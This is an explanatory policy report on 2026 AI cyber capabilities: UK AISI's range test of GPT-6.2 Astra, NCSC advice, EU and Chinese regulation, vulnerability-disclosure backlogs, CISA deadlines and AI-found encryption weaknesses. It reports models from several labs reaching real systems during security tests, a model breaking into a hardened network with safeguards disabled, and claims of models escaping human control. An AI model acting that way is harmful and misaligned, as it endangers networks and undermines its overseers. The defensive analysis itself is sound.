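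Twelve successes in a row are much more informative than three in ten. Such a streak would be very unlikely if GPT‑6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were below about 74 percent. The comparison with GPT‑5.6 Sol is less certain, because UK AISI said Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

UK AISI was most struck that the Astra models got in by forming hypotheses about the protected services, designing experiments to test those hypotheses, and building or repairing their own tools. It had not seen this on its earlier ranges. It concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking. OpenAI gives that rating for skill with zero-days, or for the ability to invent and carry out a complete new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal, which is close to what the Astra models did.

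### How far the December result applies to real networks

UK AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses in the public versions. An ordinary subscriber who asked GPT‑6.2 Astra to do the same thing should run into refusals and monitoring. The test therefore shows what someone could do after defeating the safeguards or stealing the weights, but not how difficult either would be.

A mistake in the router's settings also helped the models. They were supposed to start outside the protected part of the network, without a login, but the mistake let them pass off their connections as coming from inside and reach internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. UK AISI treats the result as an attack by someone who already has a foothold. The test therefore can't show that the models would have got in from the public internet. This limitation is less serious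 because real attackers often get a foothold by tricking an employee, as happened at Binance. The next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

The network had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. GPT‑6.2 Astra typically needed more than 15 hours, which is long enough for an alert employee to notice odd activity and disconnect a machine. But many organisations have nobody watching overnight, and the model might work more carefully if it had a reason to.

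Zorz lists further limits of the test in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The testers turned off one Windows protection because it worked badly in the simulation, and the systems had only the updates available before September. The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or leftovers from old projects. A real company's network gives an attacker more to search but also more forgotten accounts and neglected machines to exploit.

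Lack of internet access also held the models back, since they couldn't look anything up or download new tools. Cutting off access was a sensible precaution, because over the summer models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real systems during security tests. A bigger budget, better supporting software or expert advice could also have improved the results, which is why UK AISI calls them "a floor, not a ceiling".

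Constantin reported that UK AISI tested GPT‑6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, a few days before OpenAI released it. UK AISI could not have ordered a delay. It published the results on 1 December, including the setup error, so outsiders can debate what they mean, which isn't possible with the NSA's classified benchmark.

### What the National Cyber Security Centre advises

UK AISI measures what a model can do, while the NCSC works out what that means for Britain and tells organisations how to protect themselves. The NCSC's threat assessments combine classified intelligence with information from companies, academic research and public sources, so it can consider whether a hostile state is likely to use an ability that UK AISI has seen only in a simulation. The NCSC's parent agency, GCHQ, faces the same conflict as the NSA between repairing flaws and using them.

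The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy test on the day UK AISI published it. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, by the NCSC's Peter Haigh, argues that progress in frontier models changes the risks for every organisation. The NCSC warned that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency considered it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet its basic security standards. It expected such attacks to be detectable, which helps only if somebody responds in time.

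Its advice to technical teams is mostly familiar:

- Disconnect anything that doesn't need to be on the internet, and put many of the remaining systems behind a company login.
- Install patches for internet-facing systems within hours instead of days, and monitor those systems continuously.
- Replace or remove old systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor, and until then assume that an attacker may already be inside.
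- Use passkeys, which resist phishing, and keep backups that have been tested.

An organisation that last analysed its risks in 2025 should do so again. For a hospital with the missing length check, the first item is probably the most useful. If only logged-in staff can send a scanned letter, an outsider can't send the program a long file name. The hospital then has some protection even against flaws nobody has found yet. Patching within hours is much harder for a hospital, because a faulty update could interrupt treatment.

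The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, has also told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of urgent updates as AI uncovers flaws that have sat in old code for years (The Record, *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*). By November the wave seemed to have begun. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said Linux kernel maintainers had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month (Martin, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

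Three weeks later the NCSC described "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Both statements can be true. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the attackers were using AI agents to exploit only old weaknesses. The NCSC blamed freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of commercial ones. Many of the attackers were using a program called Artex, which was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission. The agency gave no figures in these reports, so the size of the rise is hard to judge.

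British officials also use frontier models for defence. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by the technology ministry (DSIT) and the NCSC, describes weekly in-person sessions in which government teams scanned public government code for flaws, with help from UK AISI. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said that the government was finding vulnerabilities "that would have taken weeks or months to find", Expert Insights reported in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*. In September, however, Dave Chismon, another senior NCSC official, argued that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, Martin wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). If a defender's AI agent crashes a hospital's server, it causes the harm that the hospital was trying to prevent, whereas an attacker whose agent does so may just try another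 hospital.

### Allied access to American models

The United States shares signals intelligence with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand in an alliance called Five Eyes. In June the alliance warned that AI would fundamentally change hacking and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months." The members give similar advice to organisations in their own countries. NCSC New Zealand, for example, tells them to assume that somebody will break in.

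Governments can share warnings more easily than models, because a private company owns each model and decides whom to supply, within the limits set by the US government. Britain's access is the best documented, because UK AISI publishes results for models the public can't use, such as Mythos Preview. British testers also helped look for weaknesses in Claude Fable 5 before its launch. In return for giving UK AISI access, a developer gets a free test from experts who have built cyber ranges that few companies could match. A country without such an institute has to ask for access as a customer.

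Giving a restricted model to NATO would be harder than giving it to one allied agency, because NATO has 32 members and the model would be only as secure as the weakest member's logins. A developer could instead give access to the NATO staff who protect the alliance's own networks, much as it would to a company. That would help NATO's headquarters but leave each member to protect its own ministries and power stations.

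The European Commission has been in talks to get ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to restricted models. ENISA mainly advises and supports national teams across the EU and helps coordinate their response to large attacks. With a restricted model, it could check software that many member states use, and each state wouldn't have to negotiate separately with an American company. But national agencies and private operators run most of the networks that need protecting, so they would have to get ENISA's findings quickly or have access to the model themselves.

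The export controls of June 2026 showed how easily any such access can be lost. The Commerce Department's letter, which Anthropic received on 12 June, made no exception for allies. Read literally, it covered the British officials who had helped test one of the two Anthropic models it restricted. The controls lasted only 18 days and the older models stayed available, so the practical harm to allied governments was probably small. But a country that relied on the two models for its defences would have lost access to them in one evening, through no fault of its own.

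Britain has reason to worry that Washington could restrict access to American AI models. Futurescot reported that the NCSC and the technology ministry plan to use frontier AI across the country to identify and respond to threats. Buying from several American developers would protect such a system if one company failed, but not if Washington restricted them all. A government could ask for guaranteed access in a treaty or contract, though the United States would probably want an exception for emergencies.

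A downloaded open-weight model is the surest protection against losing access, because nobody can switch it off. However, the open-weight models that are best at hacking are Chinese, and they are some months behind the best American models. Running one on a government's own computers prevents its developer from seeing the data, but a cautious agency would still worry that the model had learned to overlook certain flaws. That risk seems manageable when the model is used to find bugs, since a second model can search the same code. It would be much harder to accept in a system that controls a network's defences without human approval.

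### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets binding duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

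The Act doesn't spell out what this means for hacking, but a code of practice from July 2025 gives more detail. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act. It names four kinds of risk that a developer must always examine, including "cyber offence". The developer has to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and explain its reasoning in a report to the Commission's AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. Companies that refuse must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

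Larkspur, the invented American developer, wouldn't need the EU's permission to sell Heron in France. If it had signed the code, it would normally have to give the AI Office its report by the time it launched the model. If thieves later copied Heron's weights, Larkspur would have five days from learning of the theft to send the AI Office a first report. The Commission could also test Heron and, if it found a serious risk, demand that Larkspur restrict or withdraw the model. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

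The power to have a model withdrawn resembles what the Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June, but it has a much clearer legal basis. The law names the authority in charge and specifies which models it covers, and a developer can challenge the Commission in EU courts. A developer in a dispute may still prefer the American process if it is faster. The rules give the EU less leverage than they appear to, since a company can launch a model later in Europe or not at all.

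The EU AI Act's main weakness for restricted models is that its duties apply only to models a developer places on the European market. If Larkspur gave Heron only to American partners, the AI Office might learn little about it, though hackers who stole it could attack a European hospital as easily as an American one. The Act also exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't govern a European spy agency's use of a model for hacking.

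The EU's AI Act makes no exception for open-weight models once they pose systemic risk, so a Chinese developer that offers one in Europe has the same basic duties as OpenAI. The Commission could fine the developer or tell it to stop distributing the model, but neither step would remove the copies that hackers had already downloaded.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, an initiative of French President Emmanuel Macron. The countries include France and Canada, and the companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signers promise outside testing of models "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

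The promised alerts could be useful. If OpenAI found that hackers could bypass its safeguards, a warning might let Anthropic check for the same weakness before the hackers tried it there. France and Canada could also learn of incidents that a developer had reported only to American agencies. But the Call sets no deadlines, and an alert that arrives after two months is of little use to defenders trying to patch within hours.

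The Call also sets no common limit on how dangerous a model may be, and the phrase "where appropriate" lets each company decide when outsiders should test its models. OpenAI and Anthropic already let the American and British governments test theirs, so the Call's provision on testing changes little for them. It would have changed more if Meta or the Chinese developers of open-weight models had joined. Because the United States and China did not sign, the governments that did have little direct power over the companies that build the strongest models.

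### China's position

When other governments accuse it of hacking, China typically says that it opposes all hacking and combats it under Chinese law. It also accuses the United States of doing the same or worse. In October 2025, its Ministry of State Security said the NSA had broken into the centre that keeps China's official time, starting by stealing data from employees' phones in 2022. That is plausible, since the NSA spies on foreign networks, but the specific accusations against China could be true as well. China's general denials give outsiders no details to compare with Anthropic's account of GTG‑1002 or Google's reports on Chinese groups.

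Chinese officials share some of the West's concerns about AI. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, lists automated cyberattacks, including the use of models to find and exploit vulnerabilities, among the dangers of AI. The country's top intelligence official has since expressed concerns similar to those of the Five Eyes agencies, Martin noted in September. In November 2026 *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human control and that runaway progress could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

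On 3 November China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. Measures from 2023 already regulate AI services for the Chinese public, with a strong focus on political content, but they don't address what foreign hackers do with Chinese models downloaded abroad.

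Standards for a model's whole life cycle could cover the decision to publish its weights. Beijing could require companies to test a model's hacking ability before publishing it, and forbid them to publish the most dangerous models. That would restrict hackers around the world more than anything in the Paris Call, because the open-weight models that are best at hacking come from Chinese companies. But it would also hurt China, because free models win those companies users and influence abroad. The November announcement doesn't make clear whether Beijing cares more about restricting hackers or about keeping those users and that influence. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro the same month.

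## Who repairs the flaws that AI finds?

When an AI model finds a flaw, the software's maintainers usually have to repair it, and they can't keep up. By 22 May 2026 Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in open-source software and knew of patches for only 97. In July the Trump administration launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to sort such reports and speed up repairs, but outside experts doubt it will help much. CISA has ordered civilian federal agencies to fix the most urgent flaws within three days. Agencies can also keep a flaw secret and use it for spying. The published rules for that decision date from 2017 and don't seem to cover a flaw that a company has already reported to the software's maker.

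### From discovery to patch

Suppose the company that makes the invented hospital program had published its code, and Anthropic's model flagged the missing length check on 1 March. The model could be wrong, so somebody has to confirm the flaw. Six outside security firms do most of this work for Anthropic. A reviewer would send a 300-character file name to a test copy of the program, judge how much damage an attacker could do, and check that nobody had already fixed the problem.

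On 8 March Anthropic sends the company a detailed private report. Under the software industry's usual practice, which Anthropic follows, the finder publishes the details 90 days after discovery or, if a patch comes out within that time, about 45 days after the patch. The delay gives users time to update. The deadline also pressures a company that would rather ignore the report, because the details come out on 30 May even if there is no patch.

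The company has to write the patch and check that it doesn't break anything else. This takes two weeks on average for the serious bugs that Mythos Preview finds, so suppose the patch comes out on 22 March. Anthropic publishes the details on 6 May. The hospitals are responsible for installing the patch. If the last of them take three months, they remain exposed until 22 June, more than six weeks after anyone could read how the attack works.

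Those 45 days of secrecy also protect hospitals less than they used to. GLM‑5.3 built working Firefox exploits from the fixes, without a published explanation. If an attacker's model can do the same with the hospital program, hospitals are at risk from 22 March.

No general American law sets a deadline for any of these steps. An unpaid volunteer who maintains a widely used code library can ignore a report, and the companies that depend on the library can't do much except offer help or fix their own copy.

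### How many of Project Glasswing's flaws were repaired?

Anthropic reported on 22 May that its roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, and it repeated the figure on 2 June when it expanded the programme. Neither announcement shows how many of these flaws the partners had confirmed and how many they had patched. A few partners gave their own numbers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, and Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, of which 400 were high-severity or critical.

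Anthropic gave a much fuller account of its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. The table shows what had happened to the high and critical ones by 22 May.

| Stage | High-severity or critical flaws |
|---|---|
| The model gave this rating | 6,202 |
| People checked the flaw | 1,752 |
| The flaw was real | 1,587 |
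| Reviewers agreed that it was high-severity or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had told the maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched it | 75 |

Some of the 530 skipped the checking stage, because certain maintainers preferred to get the model's findings straight away.

Nine in ten of the checked flaws were real. Mythos Preview was worse at judging severity, since reviewers agreed with its high or critical rating only 62 percent of the time. One of the confirmed flaws was in wolfSSL, a security library that runs on billions of devices. The model wrote an exploit for it that would have let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website. The maintainers have patched the flaw.

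Only 14 percent of the serious flaws that Anthropic reported had a patch. Anthropic pointed out that many reports were recent and that some maintainers fix bugs without announcing it. But it acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded, partly by a flood of poor AI-written bug reports, and that some had asked it to slow down. Anthropic had confirmed another 827 serious flaws that it hadn't yet reported.

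Companies that fix their own code are much faster. In three weeks, business customers used a weaker Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. They had paid staff who already knew the code and didn't need to persuade a stranger to act. This suggests the shortage is worst among volunteers, whose work many of those companies use for free.

The security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the low number of patches. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws. It publishes an identifier for every report and adds the project's name and the type of bug after the repair, according to a message on the security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026). Outsiders can therefore check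 more findings as patches come out, but not yet the thousands that nobody has repaired.

These counts are more than six months old. The 90-day period for every flaw in them ended by late August, so the share that has been patched has probably risen a lot. Linux kernel maintainers alone patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month this autumn, though not all of those came from Anthropic.

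### How a backlog grows

In an invented example, reviewers confirm 1,000 flaws a month and maintainers can fix 300. One in ten flaws is critical. The last two columns compare fixing flaws in order of arrival with fixing the critical ones first.

| End of month | Confirmed | Fixed | Waiting | Critical flaws waiting, order of arrival | Critical flaws waiting, worst first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
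| 1 | 1,000 | 300 | 700 | 70 | 0 |
| 6 | 6,000 | 1,800 | 4,200 | 420 | 0 |
| 12 | 12,000 | 3,600 | 8,400 | 840 | 0 |

Reviewers confirm 1,000 flaws a month and maintainers repair 300, so the backlog grows by 700 a month whatever order the maintainers work in. If they repair flaws in order of arrival, a flaw confirmed at the end of the first year is the 12,000th in that order, and they reach it in month 40, 28 months later. If they fix the worst first, a critical flaw waits a month at most, and they still have time for 200 lesser flaws each month.

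This works only while maintainers can repair critical flaws as fast as they are found. If 400 of every 1,000 were critical, the backlog would grow by 100 a month even if maintainers repaired nothing else. It also depends on accurate severity ratings. If only 62 percent of the top ratings were right, as in Anthropic's scan, maintainers would have to handle about 160 reports to fix 100 flaws that deserved priority. They would have the capacity for that in this example. A dangerous flaw that the model rated as minor is a bigger problem, because it could go unrepaired for years. Attackers can also combine several lesser flaws into a serious attack, as Mythos Preview did in the Linux kernel.

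If the model ran out of flaws to find after six months, maintainers would clear the remaining 4,200 in another 14 months, but programmers keep writing new code, and a better model may find flaws that the last one missed. Faster repair is a more dependable way to reduce the backlog. Many of Project Glasswing's partners already have Mythos Preview write patches and check new code before release, though someone who understands the program should still review a patch for a hospital.

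### The government's clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409 required the Treasury secretary to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" by 2 July, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The administration announced it in mid-July as Gold Eagle. Its job is to stop organisations from duplicating each other's scans, to confirm flaws, to decide which are most urgent, and to help get patches to the people who need them. Companies take part voluntarily.

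Reports arrive through VINCE, an online system run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Software sorts the reports and passes them to the institute's CERT Coordination Center, which has long helped researchers and software makers deal with newly found flaws. If three hospital groups each found the missing length check, the program's maker could get one confirmed report instead of three unconfirmed ones. The center could also warn other companies that had copied the faulty code.

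The order doesn't explain why the Treasury is in charge. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, points to an early emphasis on financial institutions in the department's statements. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also been involved in talks with Anthropic since April. These connections explain the Treasury's interest but don't make it good at coordinating software repairs.

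Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that researchers and software makers have built up decades of trust with CERT and have working relationships with CISA, but have no such relationships with the Treasury. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI company Corridor, would rather rebuild CISA, noting that Congress had given it the job of raising awareness about flaws. The Treasury's own security record may not reassure companies either. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) covers a House hearing that followed a breach of a Treasury system.

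It is hard to tell whether Gold Eagle is working. The White House (2026) announced in July that the clearinghouse had already begun to take in and prioritise vulnerabilities, but gave no numbers. A month later, the experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive had several doubts:

- Researchers around the world will go on scanning whatever they like and reporting directly to maintainers. Moussouris thought it more realistic to stop government agencies from duplicating each other's scans.
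- CERT doesn't have enough analysts for a programme this large, according to Moussouris. Without more money, reports could wait for weeks or months. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.
- A database of unpatched flaws is an obvious target for foreign spies, who could get from one break-in what would otherwise take hundreds.
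- Industry has set up similar projects, including Lightwell (IBM and Red Hat), Akrites (the Linux Foundation) and Athena (Chainguard), and it is unclear how Gold Eagle will fit in with them.

Software makers also have legal reasons to hesitate before telling the government about a flaw, because the admission might turn up in a lawsuit. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) pointed out that the order doesn't protect submissions from public-records requests or prevent regulators from using them against the company. A 2015 law on sharing information about hacking gives some protection, but as of July, Congress had authorised its main provisions only until 30 September.

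The experts were most hopeful about how Gold Eagle could help once a patch exists. The government knows which industries foreign hackers are targeting, so it can tell a water company which of fifty patches to install first. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of Chainguard, called this "a really important role for the government", even though his company runs a rival project.

Gold Eagle could probably do more by paying people to write and review patches for neglected open-source programs. The order also has officials look for grant money for developers of tools that detect vulnerabilities, but detection seems to need the least help, judging by Anthropic's figures.

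### CISA's three-day deadline

Organisations had been getting slower at installing patches. In 2025 they fully repaired 26 percent of the flaws that CISA lists as known to be exploited by hackers, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time to finish was 43 days. CISA officials cited these figures, from a Verizon report, when they issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

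The directive ranks a flaw by four criteria:

- The affected system is exposed to the public internet.
- An attacker can automate the whole exploit.
- The exploit gives the attacker control of the system.
- Hackers are already using it.

If a flaw meets all four, a civilian federal agency has to fix it within three days and check whether anyone has already broken in. Less dangerous flaws can wait longer. At one large agency that CISA studied, 1 percent of flaws fell under the three-day rule, and 60 percent could wait until the next system upgrade. These deadlines apply the worst-first approach from the backlog example to installing patches.

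The missing length check might meet the first three criteria as soon as Anthropic found it. It would meet the fourth only after hackers had used it against someone, so the strictest deadline would come too late for the first victim. The directive would bind a hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs but not a private hospital. Some private companies do have to follow matching rules, which FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, made mandatory for those services by 7 December. Agencies must meet the new deadlines by the same date.

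Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. An early test came in October, when hackers were exploiting critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026) reported that CISA gave agencies until that Thursday to install the patches. The extent of successful attacks was then unclear, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (2026).

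Old equipment is a separate problem because its makers no longer patch it. Directive 26-02 orders agencies to remove unsupported devices from the edge of their networks, where hackers increasingly try to break in, according to HSToday's *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Strengthen Edge Device Security*.

CISA is taking on this work after losing about a third of its staff, and the proposed cut of up to $707 million would remove nearly a quarter of its roughly $3 billion budget. Days before the PHP deadline, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who led the agency's response to vulnerabilities, was leaving. The White House also left CISA out of its new AI task force, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). Writing a three-day rule is easier than helping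 small agencies that can't meet it, which takes experienced staff.

### The choice to keep a flaw secret

American agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret for spying and other hacking. The "equities" are the agencies' competing interests. The NSA reportedly exploited one secret flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years, using a tool called EternalBlue, before it lost control of the tool. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April. In May, North Korean hackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted about a third of England's public hospital trusts. The White House published the rules for the Vulnerabilities Equities Process that November.

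Under the 2017 rules, an agency that discovers a flaw reports it to a secretariat at the NSA, which informs the other agencies within one business day. They have five business days to accept or object to the first agency's recommendation. If they object, they have about another week to agree, and after that a board of representatives from ten departments and agencies decides, by majority vote if necessary. The board weighs how widely people use the software, how much harm an attack could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful it is for intelligence. If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it reconsiders that decision once a year.

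The journalist Kim Zetter reported in 2025 that the government had disclosed 39 vulnerabilities through this process in 2023, including ten it had previously decided to keep secret. The government didn't reveal how many it was still keeping secret. Ten agencies discuss each flaw, which is probably manageable for dozens of flaws a year, but Mythos Preview flagged thousands in weeks.

### Does the process cover a company's findings?

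The rules apply to newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known, and they treat a flaw as publicly known if the software's maker knows about it. Whether a flaw found with a company's model goes through the process therefore depends on who found it and whom they told.

If NSA analysts run Mythos Preview on the hospital program and find the missing length check themselves, the government has discovered a flaw that the maker doesn't know about. The process should apply, just as it would if they had found it without AI.

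If Anthropic finds the flaw and tells both the maker and the NSA, the process doesn't seem to apply, because the maker already knows. The NSA couldn't stop the repair by keeping quiet, but it could use the flaw against foreign hospitals until they installed the patch. The 2017 rules wouldn't require other agencies to review that decision.

The rules are least clear about a company that tells the NSA about a flaw first, or shares one under a confidentiality agreement. The rules make an exception when an agreement with a private partner restricts what the government can disclose. The agency then keeps its own record of the flaw and reports it to the head of the board. Read broadly, this exception would let the NSA avoid a full review by signing such an agreement. No public evidence shows that it has done this with an AI developer.

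Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA an advisory role in the clearinghouse, but the text in the Federal Register doesn't mention the equities process or forbid the agency to use what companies submit. The NSA would lose little under a rule that nobody may use a submitted flaw for hacking, since the makers will soon patch most of those flaws anyway. The rule would also give companies, especially foreign ones, a better reason to take part.

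### Secrecy when rivals have similar models

The case for keeping some flaws secret is that intelligence agencies need them to break into hostile governments' computers and read their plans. Disclosing a flaw also doesn't make rivals disclose theirs. Since 2021, China has required software makers to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within 48 hours, so its spies may learn of some before a patch exists.

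Defenders of secrecy can also argue that two groups rarely find the same flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND study of more than 200 zero-days by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, estimated that outsiders rediscovered about 6 percent of them in a year. *Taking Stock* (2017), by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, used different data and estimated 15 to 20 percent. Even at the higher rate, others would usually take a few years to find a secret flaw.

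Both estimates describe human researchers, who have different habits and look in different places. AI models probably find the same flaws much more often, because thousands of people can run the same model on the same code. If Chinese open-weight models are four to seven months behind American ones, a flaw that an American model finds today may be within a rival's reach before the board's yearly review, while American hospitals are still running the faulty program.

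When flaws are easier to find, each one is also less valuable to the NSA. An agency that can find a replacement in a week loses much less by disclosing a flaw than it did when an exploit took a team of experts a year. Flaws in a few well-defended targets will remain hard to replace.

Disclosing the flaw could make hospitals that are slow to install the patch less safe for a while. That risk is a reason to prepare the repair carefully, perhaps by first warning hospitals to take the program off the internet. Keeping the flaw secret only postpones the same danger, and a rival may find the flaw in the meantime.

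The board could still keep an unusually valuable flaw secret if it is in software that few Americans use. For widely used software, the board would do better to reconsider its decision every month or two and disclose the flaw as soon as a publicly available model can find it. The NSA could check whether one can by running the newest open-weight models on the same code.

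## What happened when AI found weaknesses in encryption?

In 2026, AI models helped find several weaknesses in encryption, the mathematics that keeps data private. These are much harder to repair than a software flaw that a patch can fix. Anthropic published attacks on two newer encryption methods. Nobody was using the first yet, and an expert panel judged the attack on the second far from practical. Anthropic and OpenAI also found weaknesses in methods that protect the internet today. They reported these to the US government and have not published them. On 2 December, the NSA urged the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to newer methods. According to anonymous sources, the agency had already asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to pause research on breaking encryption and is considering longer-lasting restrictions.

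### What encryption protects

When a clinic sends a hospital a letter about a patient over the internet, the letter passes through machines that belong to strangers. Encryption scrambles it so that only someone with the right key can read it. The hospital publishes one key, which anybody can use to lock a message, and keeps a private key that unlocks it. The company that makes the hospital's software uses its own private key to add a digital signature to each patch, and the hospital's computers check the signature with the company's public key. Anyone who worked out the company's private key could send hospitals malicious software that their computers would accept as a genuine patch.

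RSA, a method from 1977, relies on the difficulty of factoring. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is easy, but finding 53 and 61 from 3,233 alone is harder. An RSA public key contains such a product, and anyone who finds its two factors can work out the private key. In the common version, RSA-2048, the product has 617 digits, and no published method can factor it in a useful time. Elliptic-curve cryptography, also very widely used, relies on a different problem that is easy in one direction and hard in the other, and it uses shorter keys.

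A large enough quantum computer, a machine that uses quantum physics to speed up certain calculations, could solve both problems. Nobody has built one yet. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* defines the newer methods as algorithms designed to withstand such machines. These algorithms run on ordinary computers. The main American standards are ML‑KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML‑DSA, for signatures. NIST chose both, and both use mathematical objects called lattices.

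The underlying problem is like school algebra with deliberate errors added. Suppose the secret is the pair of numbers 3 and 5. Anyone can recover it from the equations 2x + y = 11 and x + 4y = 23. If somebody changes the totals to 12 and 22, solving the equations gives the wrong answer, and an attacker has to look for whole numbers that nearly fit. That is still easy with two unknowns, but real keys have hundreds, and no known method can handle that many in practice, even with a quantum computer.

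### Why nobody can patch the mathematics

A fast way of factoring would work against every correctly written copy of RSA, so there would be no coding mistake to fix, unlike with the missing length check. Users would have to replace RSA at both ends of a connection, because a hospital can't use the new method with a clinic that only has the old one. Some equipment can't be updated. The NSA warned that organisations that buy equipment without the new protections may later have to make costly hardware replacements.

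Longer keys can sometimes protect a system temporarily. The NSA suggested RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a possible stopgap for systems that can't yet switch, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). How long this protection lasts depends on how quickly the attack gets harder as keys grow, and outsiders can't judge that for an attack they haven't seen.

Governments had planned a slow move to post-quantum cryptography. An executive order from June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems of 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for signatures. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) tells agencies to remove as much of the quantum risk as feasible by the end of 2030.

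Switching also doesn't protect messages that spies have already recorded. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later. If a spy copies a patient's record that a clinic sends to a hospital with the old method in 2029, the spy can read it after getting a working attack in 2035, even if the hospital switches in 2030. Signatures are safer in this respect because a forger in 2035 can't fool a computer that already checked a patch in 2029. That may be why the order allows an extra year for them.

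### The published attacks on HAWK and lattices

HAWK, a candidate for a new American standard for post-quantum signatures, had survived two years of expert review. In July, Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack that effectively halved its key strength, as Anthropic described in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in computing. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles an attacker's work, so halving the strength of a 128-bit key cuts the steps an attack needs from 2¹²⁸ to 2⁶⁴. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had deployed it, so no systems needed replacing.

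The November papers came closer to methods that people use. On 16 November Anthropic gave its results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, and published them two weeks later. The results include a quantum attack on "structured" lattices, in which the numbers in the equations follow a pattern that keeps the keys small. ML‑KEM and ML‑DSA use lattices of this kind. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice method, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Some of its results strengthen the case for relying on unstructured lattices.

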